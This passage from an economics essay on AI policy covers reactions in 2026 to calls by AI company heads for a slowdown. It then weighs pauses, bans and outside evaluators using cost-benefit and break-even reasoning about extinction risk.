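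President Trump rejected the idea two days after Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that he told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins. Scribner (2026) counted this as one of three such refusals in three days in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. Garekar (2026) wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China, and that he and his allies consider the companies' fears overblown or self-serving.

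In terms of the break-even formula, Trump's argument is that American restraint removes little or none of the risk and gives up a large benefit. That would be a good reason not to stop alone, but it is a poor reason to refuse an agreement with China, because an agreement would raise the share of the risk that American restraint removes. Nor is it a reason to reject measures that cause almost no delay, such as using outside evaluators.

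Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also opposed slowing down. At the San Francisco conference where Amodei repeated his call, Huang urged developers to run as fast as they could, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia would sell fewer chips to AI developers in a slowdown, though this doesn't make him wrong. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* summarises economic work that offers a serious version of his position, in which faster technological progress can lower the total risk because it also brings safety sooner. Jones describes the same idea as passing quickly through a "time of perils", when people are advanced enough to be in danger but too poor to protect themselves.

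On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further and outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Besides the waiting period, regulators could block the training or release of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* noted that he proposed no values for those levels. He still considered a full pause neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He also rejected the comparison of AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on how people build it. This is a fair criticism of Jones's two 2023 models, which treat the danger of using AI as fixed, but less so of his 2025 model, in which spending can lower it.

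Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called this a very substantial delay among American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, since only the company knew the original date. Tech Trenches had also dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge because it applied only if every rival slowed down too, so the company would never have to keep it. Anthropic had warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. That warning is some evidence that restraint has a real cost for the company, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

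Others thought Amodei's proposals too weak. Lifland wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing the lead. This limits what the United States would lose by pausing first, but only if it can restart before its lead is gone. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. In Jones's terms, a permanent ban gives up all the benefits of AI beyond that level, so justifying it requires a much higher risk than justifying a delay.

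As of early December, the American government relied only on voluntary oversight. In September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to have the auditors in place by the end of the year and to hold the first meeting of an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027. Trump still said that nobody could put the brakes on AI. The Business Times judged that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely.

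### When nobody knows the probabilities

Cost-benefit analysis is least reliable when a small change in an unmeasured input reverses the answer. The EPA's dose-response coefficients were uncertain, but the Protocol's benefits far exceeded its costs at either end of their range. In Jones's first model, by contrast, with γ at 1, raising the yearly risk from 1 to 2 percent changes the recommendation from using AI for 40 years to not using it at all. Two economists who disagree only about this risk could give a president opposite advice, and no survey or experiment can settle their disagreement.

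The very large value of a whole population creates another difficulty. If a fall in risk of 1 in 12,000 is worth 1 percent of GDP, or $290 billion, then anyone who describes a way for everyone to die and claims a small chance of preventing it can ask for that much. Nobody can tell a probability of 1 in 12,000 from zero when there is no track record. A government would soon run out of money if it accepted every such claim, so it would have to choose among them on some basis other than the calculation.

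A defender of the method can answer that uncertainty about a risk does not make its probability zero. An official who thinks that risks of 0.1 percent and 10 percent are equally likely should, on the usual theory, act on the average, which is about 5 percent. With the correction to Jones's model, that would still justify spending about 8 percent of GDP a year. Doubts about the high estimate therefore reduce the justified spending but do not eliminate it. But the average comes almost entirely from the high estimate, so the result depends on how much weight that estimate deserves, which is also a matter of judgment.

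The alternatives to cost-benefit analysis also have problems. The maximin rule, which judges options only by their worst outcomes, would favour stopping if all countries could stop together, since few outcomes are worse than extinction. It doesn't clearly favour either choice for a country acting alone, because somebody else may build the dangerous system even if that country stops, so the worst outcome is extinction either way. The rule also ignores how likely each outcome is, which is the one thing a pause by a single country might change.

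Irreversibility gives a better reason for caution. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that adopting a powerful technology later can be best if its harms cannot be undone. A country can still adopt AI after waiting a year, but nobody can reverse an extinction. The argument requires a reasonable chance of learning something useful during the wait, but not an exact probability of extinction. It is weaker if the country would permanently lose its lead by waiting, and it does little to answer the objection that some people will die during the delay of diseases that AI might have cured.

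The break-even formula is more useful for sorting policies than for measuring the danger. If outside evaluators in every leading company cost $1 billion a year, they would need to lower the risk by only about 1 in 3.4 million to justify their cost. People who put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent and people who put it at 20 percent could both accept that the evaluators are worthwhile. A year's pause would need to lower the risk by thousands of times more if AI is as beneficial as Jones assumes, so the disagreement about probabilities matters for a pause. Evaluators could also record how often models misbehave and how well safety measures work, evidence of the kind the EPA had for skin cancer and nobody yet has for AI.
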